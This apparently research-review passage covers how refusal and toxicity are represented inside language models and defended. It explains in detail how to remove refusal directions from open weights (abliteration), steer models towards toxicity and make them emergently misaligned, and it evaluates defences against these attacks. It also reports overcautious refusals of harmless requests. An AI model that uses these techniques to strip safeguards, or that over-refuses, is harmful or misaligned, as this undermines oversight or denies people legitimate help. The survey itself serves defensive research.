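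Preference training stores the suppression in the weights, so nobody can simply leave it out. However, it may not remove much. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, less toxic, and then looked at what had changed inside. They described the output of each MLP layer as a sum:

MLP(x) = m(1)v(1) + m(2)v(2) + …, where m(i) = f(k(i) · x)

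Each v(i) is a fixed vector that the layer can add to the residual stream. The matching k(i) is the pattern that triggers it, and f passes positive numbers and mostly blocks negative ones. Lee and colleagues trained a toxicity probe that was 94% accurate and looked for the vectors v(i) closest to the probe's direction. These vectors promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting the probe's direction from the last layer's activations lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, while DPO lowered it to 0.208. The two methods reduced fluency by about the same amount.

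DPO barely changed the toxic vectors. All the model's parameters, including these vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their earlier values. Many tiny changes across the layers shifted x away from the patterns that trigger toxic vectors. If k · x was 0.5 before training and the shift contributes −0.7, the new value is −0.2, and f blocks most of it. The toxic vector is still there, and an input could still trigger it. Lee and colleagues reactivated such vectors and made the model toxic again.

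Lee and colleagues studied one old, small model, which is weak evidence about current models that go through much more post-training. Orgad and colleagues found that alignment training makes the weights behind harmful answers more separable from the rest, so it can reorganise a model more than Lee and colleagues saw. But Lee and colleagues' result should still make developers cautious about the benefit of DPO after toxic pretraining, because the model may keep more of the mechanisms that produce toxic text even though its scores improve.

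### Different starting points

The model's starting rate of toxic answers also affects how much suppression and amplification appear to achieve. Suppose a model gives a toxic answer with probability σ(z), and steering by a given amount moves z equally far in either direction. At z = 0, half the model's answers are toxic, and lowering or raising z by 2 changes that to 12% or 88%. A better-behaved model might start at z = −3, with 4.7% of its answers toxic. Lowering z by 2 then reduces the rate to 0.7%, a drop of 4 percentage points, while raising it by 2 increases the rate to 27%, a rise of 22 points. The same amount of steering appears to help the attacker much more, but only because the developer had little toxicity left to remove.

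The baseline makes published comparisons hard to interpret. In *STEERINGSAFETY*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) steered three models towards answering harmful requests and away from bias and hallucination. They measured unwanted changes in the models' other behaviour, which they call entanglement, as differences in test scores rather than cosines. With one method, the ratio of intended effect to side effects was between 6.0 and 9.4 for harmful requests, compared with 2.0 to 4.1 for bias and −1.0 to 1.2 for hallucination. This does not clearly show an advantage for attackers, because the models already did well on the bias tests, which left less room for improvement. With another method, the Qwen model also had a better ratio for bias than for harmful requests.

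A fairer test adds and subtracts the same vector. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) made refusal vectors from seven safety datasets and tested them on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3. They measured how often subtracting a vector turned a refusal of a harmful request into an answer, and how often adding it turned an answer to a harmless request into a refusal. Their score is the average of the two proportions. They tried many steering strengths and counted a success if any of them worked, so the score measures what a vector can achieve across all those strengths rather than at a single one.

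A vector made from all the datasets together worked well for both removing and adding refusals. It got Tülu to answer 95% of the harmful requests it had refused and to refuse nearly all of the harmless ones it had answered. For Llama, the figures were 92% and 98%. Adding refusals was easiest on tests of overcautious refusal, whose harmless requests can look harmful. Making the models refuse ordinary harmless requests took about as strong a push as making them answer harmful ones. Refusal in these models therefore seems about as easy to add as to remove, once we allow for how near each request was to the boundary between answering and refusing.

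Bodin and colleagues expected the best vectors to come from a model's own fine-tuning data. On Tülu, the three datasets from its own training averaged 0.957, against 0.891 for the other four. But the same three also did best on Llama, averaging 0.911 against 0.821, even though the researchers know of no overlap between Llama's fine-tuning data and any of the seven datasets. The quality of the examples probably matters more than whether the model has seen them, so keeping safety data secret gives a developer little protection. Both models were built on the same Llama base, though, and vectors may not transfer as well between less similar models.

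### What predicts steerability

Some datasets give better steering vectors because their examples point more consistently in one direction. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested 36 behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. For each behaviour, they made a difference-in-means vector from pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not. Steering worked better when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along the vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a longer study, likewise found that closer alignment between the differences predicted stronger effects and fewer failures.

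In Braun and colleagues' tests, steering moved about a third of cases the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. A poorly represented behaviour is therefore hard for anyone to increase or reduce with a single vector. The researchers also made vectors from the same examples with differently worded prompts. Some of these vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.07, yet the different kinds of prompt gave similar results overall, so a behaviour may have several usable directions.

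Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = (distance between the two average activations)² / (total variance of both groups)

If the averages are 2 apart and each group has a total variance of 1, the ratio is 2²/(1 + 1) = 2. If each variance rises to 4, the ratio falls to 0.5. Across the six models, the correlation between this ratio and steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82. Steerability is how much the model's preference for one answer changes per unit of steering. Because it is the slope of a straight line, high steerability helps attackers and defenders equally as long as the line fits.

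This kind of separation differs from low entanglement. Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations from features whose true directions they knew. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference in averages matched the true direction, but at −0.01 with the largest overlap between features. The experiment's design may partly explain this. If unrelated features are equally common in both groups, they cancel out on average when the researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, no matter how much the features overlap. In real text, toxicity tends to come with anger and slang, which would not cancel.

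Li and colleagues' model with 10% toxic data responded more to steering and was also damaged more by it. This may be partly because the toxic data gave the researchers a more accurate toxicity direction without reducing its overlap with other concepts. The symmetry argument would still apply, because an accurate direction is as useful for adding toxicity as for removing it.

### Does fine-tuning reuse existing directions?

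An attacker who can train the model doesn't have to know any direction, because training may find one. The best evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Researchers first discovered this by training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect with incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

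To see what the harmful fine-tuning had changed, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks each activation down into a few directions from a very large learned set. They trained it on activations from GPT-4o's base model on pretraining text, so the bad advice did not shape the directions. They then took the 1,000 directions whose activity had risen most after the fine-tuning and steered along each to see which ones affected misalignment.

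One of the most influential directions, labelled "toxic persona", was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. The researchers limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. This is good evidence that a single direction can both cause and reduce misalignment, although they tested adding and subtracting it on different models with different baselines.

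They also showed why training would favour this direction. Let g be the gradient of the training loss, meaning the direction in activation space in which the loss rises fastest. Then, for a small α,

L(h + αv) ≈ L(h) + α(v · g)

If v · g is negative, moving along v lowers the loss, so training favours weight changes that produce this move. Wang and colleagues tested this by steering the original model along the toxic persona direction, without fine-tuning it. Steering lowered the model's loss on every bad-advice dataset and raised it on almost every good-advice one. Steering towards a generally toxic character even made the model better at predicting bad advice about cars, which helps explain why narrow training has such broad effects.

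Wang and colleagues describe similar results from Soligo and colleagues, who found a difference-in-means direction for general misalignment. Adding it to an aligned model made the model misaligned, and ablating it from several misaligned models improved them. But one direction does not explain everything, because in Wang and colleagues' models, different datasets caused different mixtures of bad behaviour and activated different directions, several of them related to sarcasm.

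Fine-tuning may also create new structure. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained five kinds of model on wrong answers and found that their activations became almost linearly separable from those of honest versions. In two of the five, the difference lay close to one direction, while in another two it was spread over many. The study attributes the separation to the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning could still have reused an existing direction, because a shift along one would also separate the two versions.

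Zhao and colleagues found that a model may still recognise harm after harmful training, even if that training exploits an existing concept. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts in safe models, then applied them after harmful fine-tuning. The probes scored a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a harmless one 75% to 99.5% of the time, depending on the model and the condition. Models that had never had safety training did almost as well as safe ones, so this ability probably comes from pretraining. Vocabulary explains some of the result, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 84%.

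*Q-realign* (2026), by contrast, reports that harmful fine-tuning markedly reduced the separation between harmful and harmless activations. The two results may measure different things, since a probe can still rank prompts correctly when the groups have moved closer together or shifted as a whole. In the study that reused its probes, the original cut-off between harmful and harmless often stopped working, with accuracy of 60% or less in 49 of 72 cases. A defender would need to recalibrate a detector after fine-tuning, or it could miss many of the harmful prompts even though it still ranks them above harmless ones.

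### Defensive uses during fine-tuning

A developer can use the same directions to notice harmful training early. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona direction became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the model still scored zero for misalignment. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Repair took only 35 training steps on secure code, which reduced the misalignment score to 0.1%. However, the direction did not give a clear warning for every kind of bad data, since flawed answers written by people made some models both incoherent and misaligned without strongly activating it.

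Developers can also steer a model during training to keep it from learning a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how researchers do this with persona vectors, which are difference-in-means directions for traits. They steer the model toward the unwanted trait while it trains. For example, if fitting the data requires a shift of 3 along the trait's direction and steering supplies it, training does little to build that shift into the weights. The shift then disappears when the developer removes the steering after training.

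This turns the main weakness of run-time steering into an advantage, because the method depends on leaving the steering out. A more accurate direction should also help, since the steering would then supply more of the trait and less of anything else. But the method protects only against training that the developer controls. It could help a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, while an attacker with a copy of the weights would not use it.

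### The missing test

Under the loss argument, a clean representation could speed up harmful fine-tuning. If moving along a harmful direction lowers the training loss by 0.10 but its side effects raise the loss by 0.08, the net reduction is 0.02. If a cleaner direction cut the side effects to 0.02, the net reduction would be 0.08, and training would favour that direction much more strongly. This is a hypothesis, and entanglement may hardly slow fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can change many weights at once and correct side effects as it goes.

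No published study appears to have directly tested whether models that represent a harmful concept more cleanly need less fine-tuning to turn harmful. The closest is *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026), which tested models that seemed safe in ordinary tests but had internal states nearer to harm. These models needed only 5 steps of harmful fine-tuning to comply with most harmful requests, while the originals needed 10 to 25. Being near to harm is different from representing it cleanly, so this result does not settle the question.

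This would be straightforward to measure. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) defines a model's resistance as the number of training steps needed to push its harmfulness past a chosen threshold, and recommends testing a wide range of training conditions. Someone could apply this to Li and colleagues' models by suppressing toxicity to the same level in each, then fine-tuning them all on the same toxic text. However, the model with 10% toxic data might cross the threshold sooner simply because it had already been trained on more toxic text. A convincing test would therefore need a comparison model that was trained on the same amount of toxic text but represents toxicity less cleanly.

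## Does stronger safety training make refusal easier to remove?

Developers want to suppress toxicity but keep refusal, so if refusal has a clean direction, subtracting it benefits the attacker. Arditi and colleagues tested how well this attack works on 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Some had learned to refuse from example answers and others from preference training.

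### What one direction controls

For each model, the researchers found a single difference-in-means direction and removed it from the activations. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Without the direction, they refused far less often, and a separate safety classifier judged many of their answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous. A direction that was only correlated with refusal would be unlikely to have both effects, so these results are strong evidence that the direction controls refusal.

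Removing the refusal direction did little other damage. The largest Llama 3 model scored 79.8% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 79.9% before, and 90.8% on mathematics problems, compared with 91.2%. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, where scores fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Its questions cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. Some of the loss also came from the way the researchers estimated the direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and the TruthfulQA loss from removing these was about 40% smaller.

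This is the clearest case in which a clean representation weakens a safeguard, because the attacker can remove refusal and keep a model that is almost as capable as before. Arditi and colleagues put the cost of removing refusal from a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5 of computing, and they needed no examples of harmful answers. A is therefore close to zero for anyone who has the weights of such a model.

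Here the attacker exploits the model's representation of refusal, not its representation of harm. Harm can stay represented after refusal is gone, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* found that harm was still linearly encoded in chat models that had lost refusal through directional ablation or had never had it, even after further training against a fixed probe for harmful content.

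The edited models also kept following instructions, including instructions to be safe. The largest Llama 2 model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 4.4% with its default system prompt, which told it to avoid harmful content. An attacker who controls the system prompt can remove this protection.

Attackers who can only type prompts may be exploiting the same mechanism. In a small Qwen model, Arditi and colleagues added an optimised string of text to harmful requests, which reduced the refusal direction's activity almost to the level for harmless requests. They studied only one string and one model, so the result only suggests how such attacks work in general.

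### Why refusal gathers along one direction

Refusals in training data often begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, argues that this repetition helps to concentrate refusal in very few directions. When training makes a first word r more likely, it pushes the last layer's activation in the direction

w(r) − [p(1)w(1) + p(2)w(2) + …]

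Each w is the output vector for a word in the vocabulary, and each p is the probability the model currently gives that word. If every refusal starts with the same word, then requests about weapons and requests about fraud both produce a push that contains the same w(r). Refusals that start with different words produce pushes in different directions.

Labunets measures this spread with the stable rank, which is the total squared size of a set of vectors divided by their squared size along the strongest direction. It is 1 when all the vectors lie on one line. For the first words of the refusals, it equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I", about 1.4 if 70% start with the same word, and 4 if four first words are equally common. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that Labunets studied, the activations behind refusal had a stable rank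 of only about 1 to 3.

To test whether varied openings help, Labunets taught copies of this model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different first words. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. Copies with more varied refusals had a higher stable rank, and removing one direction undid fewer of their refusals. This supports the proposed cause, although the experiment was small and did not include removing several directions.

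Labunets also compared the versions of the model that its developer released after each stage of training. The pretrained model rarely refused. After fine-tuning on example answers, it refused nearly all the harmful test requests, and removing the refusal direction eliminated some of these refusals. After preference training and reinforcement learning, it refused about as often, but removing the direction eliminated many more refusals. Concentration does not seem to explain this, because the stable rank and the direction itself barely changed between these versions. Each stage used different data and objectives, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

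### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training is a more direct attempt to strengthen refusal. An algorithm searches for small disturbances that make the model misbehave, and the model learns to behave well despite them. Embedding-space adversarial training disturbs the numbers that represent the input tokens, while latent adversarial training disturbs activations inside the model.

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, expected disturbances inside the model to scatter refusal and make it harder to remove. They compared the standard Llama 2 7B chat model with two further trained versions, one for each kind of training. For each model, they applied singular value decomposition to the differences in activations between 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, to find the perpendicular directions, or components, that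 accounted for most of the variance. They then removed each model's own refusal direction and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

| Training | Variance in first component | Variance in second component | Refusal after removal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 49.43% | 4.76% | 20.38% | 16.91% to 23.85% |
| Embedding-space adversarial | 43.76% | 4.79% | 38.08% | 33.91% to 42.25% |
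| Latent adversarial | about 54% | about 20% | 16.92% | 13.71% to 20.13% |

Latent adversarial training put about 74% of the variance into two components, compared with about 54% for standard training. It also left the model with the lowest refusal rate after removal, but this is only weak evidence that stronger safety training made refusal easier to remove. The refusal rates for latent adversarial and standard training differ by 18 requests out of 520, and their confidence intervals overlap. The difference is about 1.4 standard errors if we treat the two sets of answers as independent, so it could easily be chance. The firmer result is that embedding-space adversarial training made refusal harder to remove, since its advantage is much larger and hard to attribute to chance.

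The researchers' forum summary, *Latent Adversarial Training (LAT) Improves the Representation of Refusal*, describes refusal in the latent version as more distributed, while their paper calls it more concentrated. Both descriptions can fit the figures. The first component was about ten times as large as the second in the standard model but less than three times as large in the latent version, so the latent version relied more on a second direction for refusal. But the two components together accounted for more of the variance than in the standard model.

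For an attack that removes one direction, the first component's share of the variance may matter more than the total for two. Versions with a larger first component kept less of their refusal, but the relationship is loose. Compared with the standard model, the latent version's first component was about 5 points larger and its refusal about 3 points lower, while the embedding-space version's first component was about 6 points smaller and its refusal about 18 points higher. Variance between harmful and harmless requests also includes differences in subject matter that may have nothing to do with refusal.

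Abbas and colleagues also took a direction from one version and removed it from the activations of another. The latent version's direction was the most effective against all three versions, but the latent version was also better at withstanding directions from the other two. That resistance gives little protection against an attacker who has the weights and can compute the model's own direction. More worryingly, attackers could use a well-trained open model to get a better direction for attacking related models. All of these results come from one model released in 2023, and developers have since designed training methods specifically to withstand ablation.

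### Safety pretraining and adversarial prompts

Maini and colleagues released several versions of their 1.7-billion-parameter model, each pretrained with a different combination of safety measures. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested how well these versions still refused requests after abliteration, a common name for removing a model's refusal direction. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after the edit. An OpenAI model judged whether each answer was a refusal, and on a small sample its labels had a correlation of about 0.98 with human labels.

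The version that combined safe data, rewritten harmful text, refusals and harmfulness tags lost the fewest refusals after the edit. Adding either tags or refusals to the safe and rewritten data also helped. The version with only safe and rewritten data refused the most harmful requests before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. How often a model refuses before the edit is therefore a poor guide to how well its refusals will survive. Agnihotri and colleagues think that combining measures spreads safety across more of the model's features, but they did not measure this.

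The study used 50 harmful requests, so each one counts for 2 percentage points, and it reports no error bars. Its method may also have missed the refusal direction in some models. As described, the method subtracts each group's own average from the activations before looking for a direction, which would erase the difference in averages that Arditi and colleagues relied on. A model could then keep refusing because the edit removed the wrong direction. The study also counted refusals without checking whether the other answers were harmful, and a model trained on little harmful text might stop refusing but still give harmless answers.

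In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model during training that keeps generating new adversarial prompts as the model changes. They tested it with a fixed set of adversarial prompts and with new ones optimised against each version, and measured how often it refused safe requests that resembled harmful ones.

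| Training steps | Success of fixed prompts | Success of new prompts | Refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 66.4% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 22.8% |

The early model was robust only because it was not useful, giving helpful answers to none of 60 ordinary requests. It became easier to attack as it became more helpful.

Refusal control stayed close to one-dimensional throughout this training, with an effective rank (a measure of how many directions the signal occupies) near 1.24. The best direction for controlling refusal moved from a late layer to an early one between steps 100 and 250. This move can't explain robustness, because ordinary fine-tuning caused the same move sooner and left the model much easier to attack at most stages.

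At step 500, removing the direction cut the success of the fixed adversarial prompts from 25% to 0.3%. Removing the three strongest directions at the same layer stopped those prompts entirely, but it also raised refusal of safe requests to 96.8%. These results were surprising because removing the refusal direction had suppressed refusal in Arditi and colleagues' models. Lan and colleagues' study therefore shows that adversarial training doesn't necessarily spread refusal out, but it doesn't show that this training made refusal easier to remove. The study covers one model and one training run of each kind.

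### One direction, a cone or several?

Arditi and colleagues presented their finding as proof that a direction controlling refusal exists, not as a careful study of how best to find one. Later researchers disagree about whether it is the only one. If it is, removing it would disable refusal, but developers would also have only one direction to protect.

Wollschläger and colleagues describe refusal as a cone:

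r = λ(1)b(1) + λ(2)b(2) + … + λ(n)b(n), with every λ at least 0

The b's are perpendicular directions, and any direction r inside the cone can be used to add or remove refusal. If b(1) points right and b(2) points up, for example, the cone is the upper-right quarter of the plane. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma, Qwen and Llama model they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, though less so in larger Qwen models.

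A large cone may help an attacker more than a defender. If removing any one direction in it suppresses refusal, a larger cone gives the attacker more options and the developer no backup. A defence that disguises one direction would also leave the others exposed.

A developer would benefit if a model had several separate refusal mechanisms, so that it kept refusing when one failed. Perpendicular refusal directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms, because later layers can mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one of two perpendicular refusal directions also weakened the other in later layers. They then searched for directions that barely affected each other at any layer and found several. Removing any one of these suppressed refusal less than removing the difference-in-means direction, but in a small Gemma model, removing enough of them together suppressed it more.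 This is evidence for more than one mechanism, although the search optimised every direction towards the same target answers and so may have missed some differences between the directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) gives a different account, in which many directions share one core. The researchers computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with crimes to saying that a question is incomplete. The cosines between them were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the 11 made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, for example by citing the law or saying that it has no body. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders and found a core of features common to all 11 kinds, along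 with others specific to a style or subject.

Two directions can have the same effect when added but different effects when removed. Suppose each refusal direction is 0.71c + 0.71s, where c is a shared core and s is a style unique to that kind of refusal. The core and the styles all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so any two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.5. Steering by 1 along either direction raises the activation's component along c by 0.71, so both encourage refusal equally. Now take an activation of length 1 along the first direction. Removing the first direction eliminates its core component, but removing the second only lowers it from 0.71 to 0.35, so half the refusal signal remains.

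Joad and colleagues' removal results look much like this. Most directions based on a single kind of refusal undid less than a quarter of refusals across a mixed set of requests, while a direction based on all 11 kinds undid 70% to 87%, depending on the model. However, their main safety direction undid only 2% to 14%, which is hard to reconcile with the near-total removal that Arditi and colleagues achieved using harmful requests alone. Each of the 11 directions came from as few as 32 requests, so some may be poor estimates. If the shared-core account is right, teaching a model to refuse for more reasons or in more styles will protect it only if this also divides the core. Labunets's experiment gives some hope that varied openings can divide it, at least in a small model.

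Model size may also matter. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that removing one direction suppressed much of the refusal in smaller Qwen3 models but had little effect in larger ones, where removing several worked better. The largest model still refused most harmful requests. This fits Agnihotri and colleagues' finding that a Qwen3 model lost no refusals, and it looks more like the redundancy a defender would want. But most of the extra directions did not produce refusal when Winninger added them, so they may support refusal without controlling it. Newer training has not reliably produced such resistance either, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026), which compared older and newer releases in five pairs, including some newer models from 2026.

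## Can refusal be made harder to find inside the model?

To remove refusal from a model, an attacker first has to find it. Attackers usually compute the difference-in-means direction, which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. This works only if that direction controls refusal. Developers have tried to prevent the attack by training the model to keep refusing after an attacker removes the direction, adding false signals that lead the attacker to a different direction, or making the representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap so that the difference between their averages is too small to be useful.

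### Training refusal to survive removal

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, simulated the attack during training. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), computes a refusal direction at each layer and selects the one whose removal does most to make the model produce harmful answers. It removes that direction and adjusts the weights so that the edited model gets worse at producing those answers. It also trains the unedited model to keep giving safe answers.

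ART weakened the attack without stopping it. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing the refusal direction produced harmful answers to 93% of test requests without ART and 49% with it. These figures overstate how often a single edited model would give harmful answers, because Kuo and colleagues tried many combinations of layer and strength and counted a success if any worked. ART also made the Gemma model refuse 11% of harmless instructions, up from none. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ART lowered the success rate of direction removal from 99% to 65% but made no difference to harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded about 77% of the time with or without ART.

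Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, describe several related defences. ReFAT (refusal-feature adversarial training) and DeepRefusal also train the model to refuse even when a direction computed from average activations has been removed. Extended refusal spreads refusal across more token positions. Brugere and colleagues object that these defences all leave the activations for harmful and harmless requests as easy to separate as before. An attacker can therefore compute a new direction from different requests, or at a different layer or position.

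Tests of ReFAT have produced conflicting results. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) tested a published 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with ReFAT. Removing the refusal direction succeeded on 4.4% of harmful requests, compared with 85.1% for the original model. Brugere and colleagues had to rebuild ReFAT from its description, and their versions were on average more harmful under attack than models with no defence. When Muhamed and colleagues trained ReFAT versions of other models, the attack's success rate ranged from 0% on a Yi model to 57.6% on a Mistral model. ReFAT's protection therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the training settings.

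The published Llama version had other weaknesses. It answered only 60.4% of safe questions that resembled harmful ones, compared with 94.8% for the original. An automated search over many possible weight edits still succeeded 85.3% of the time.

### Aliases and decoys

Some of a model's weight matrices write to the residual stream and others read from it. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, changes the matrices that write so that they replace the refusal signal with a random vector, called an alias. For a single refusal direction r and alias a, the new matrix is

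W′ = W + (a − r)rᵀW

When the old matrix would have written r, the new one writes r + (a − r) = a, and any output perpendicular to r stays the same. Truong then adjusts the matrices that read from later layers so that they respond to the alias as they used to respond to r.

Truong tested aliases using a score that is higher when a model refuses more. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the refusal direction lowered the score from 10.0 to 5.7 without aliases and from 10.2 to 7.8 with them. In a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, the score after the attack was −16.0 without aliases and −1.3 with them, so the attack still partly worked. The aliases also lowered the Gemma model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 56% to 34%. Truong tried only one attack and points out that aliases are useless if the original weights are already public. This applies to any defence that changes the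 weights, because an attacker can edit the unprotected version instead.

Muhamed and colleagues leave the refusal signal in place and add a larger decoy. They change a few MLP neurons that have little effect on the model so that they respond to the refusal signal by writing strongly in a direction perpendicular to it.

Suppose harmful requests raise the refusal signal by 1 and the decoy by 10. The attacker's direction, which is the difference between the averages, is then (1, 10), and its cosine with the refusal direction is 1/√101, or about 0.1. Removing this direction from an activation that contains only the refusal signal reduces that signal by about 1%. But an activation of (1, 10) lies entirely along the attacker's direction, so the attack would remove both the decoy and the refusal signal. In this simple picture, a decoy that always rises in proportion to refusal therefore gives no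 protection. In the experiments, the attack succeeded 92% of the time against a linear decoy of this sort.

Muhamed and colleagues use neurons whose output is roughly the square of the refusal signal when that signal is strong, so the decoy and the signal do not rise in proportion. They also optimise the decoy's direction by simulating the attack and penalising any change the attack makes to the model's output. This simulation may matter more than the geometry. On the Llama 3 model, the attack succeeded 1.8% of the time against the full method, 43.2% without the simulation and 72.3% against random perpendicular decoys.

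Adding decoys takes about two minutes of optimisation on one processor, and they kept the attack's success rate below 10% in all six model families tested. They protect much less against an attacker who recomputes the direction after each removal. When Muhamed and colleagues did this for up to eight rounds, the success rate reached 65% against a version with more varied decoys. Rates against three other defences were similar, at 58% to 75%. However, the repeated attack also made the model worse. After eight rounds, the decoy model scored 5.82 on a test of conversation quality, compared with 7.89 for the original model before any attack.

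### How INSEP makes requests overlap

INSEP, Brugere and colleagues' own defence, is designed to leave the attacker with almost nothing to estimate. Linear concept erasure methods also make a concept harder to find. One repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the directions it uses. Another, LEACE, guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept, while changing the activations as little as possible. Brugere and colleagues argue that erasing refusal from the activations would also erase the behaviour, because later layers need some signal to trigger refusal. Deleting that signal is what the attacker is trying to do.

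INSEP instead reduces one particular kind of separation while training the model to behave as before. It takes each request's reading along the difference-in-means direction and computes

separability = (mean harmful reading − mean harmless reading)² / (variance of harmful readings + variance of harmless readings)

If the mean readings are 3 and 1 and each variance is 1, the separability is 4/2 = 2. If the means move to 2.1 and 1.9, it drops to 0.04/2 = 0.02. Shrinking all the activations would not lower the separability, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor. The ratio resembles the one that Bhattarai and Alhanai found to predict steerability, except that INSEP measures the variance only along the chosen direction.

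Each training step works as follows:

1. INSEP samples 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and records the activations at the last token of each prompt.
2. It finds the axis along which the harmful requests lie furthest from the harmless average, relative to their spread. It then picks the 64 requests of each kind that are easiest to separate along this axis.
3. It computes the difference-in-means direction from these requests at every layer, and finds the layer with the highest separability.
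4. It adjusts a small set of added weights to reduce the separability there, with penalties for changing the model's behaviour.

The second step aims to prevent the model from reducing the average difference between the two kinds of request while some requests remain easy to tell apart. For each kind, there are about 10³⁷ ways to choose 64 requests from 128, too many to check. But once INSEP has sorted the requests along the axis, the best set of each kind is always a consecutive run. There are 65 such runs of each kind, so INSEP has to compare only 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs.

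The full training loss is

L = 4d/d₀ + 4R + 2C + 2P

where d is the separability and d₀ is its value before training. R measures how far the model has moved from its original refusals of harmful requests, and C does the same for its original answers to harmless ones. P trains it to refuse even when its answer has already begun with an agreeable phrase. INSEP leaves out cases where the original model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, so that it doesn't reinforce those mistakes. The model can then lower the loss only by finding a way to refuse that depends less on the difference between the averages.

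### Comparing seven defences

Brugere and colleagues tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. They trained each defence three times on each model and tested it against five attacks. The first attack removed the difference-in-means direction, the second removed it with an added offset, and the third removed a set of local directions. The fourth searched automatically over weight edits, and the fifth forced the model to begin its answer by agreeing. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the answers from 0 to 1.

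They combined harm with three other measures of whether the model still worked:

composite = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and 1 − over-refusal) × (share of general knowledge kept)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The table gives averages over the models, except in the last column, which gives the lowest value that any model had on any of the three behaviour measures. The results for aliases cover seven models.

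| Defence | Average harm | Composite, averaging attacks | Composite, strongest attack | Worst behaviour on any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0.783 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 | 0.621 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 | 0.132 |
| Booster (a defence against fine-tuning) | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 | 0.103 |
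| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 | 0.897 |
| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 | 0.928 |
| Aliases | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 | 0.170 |

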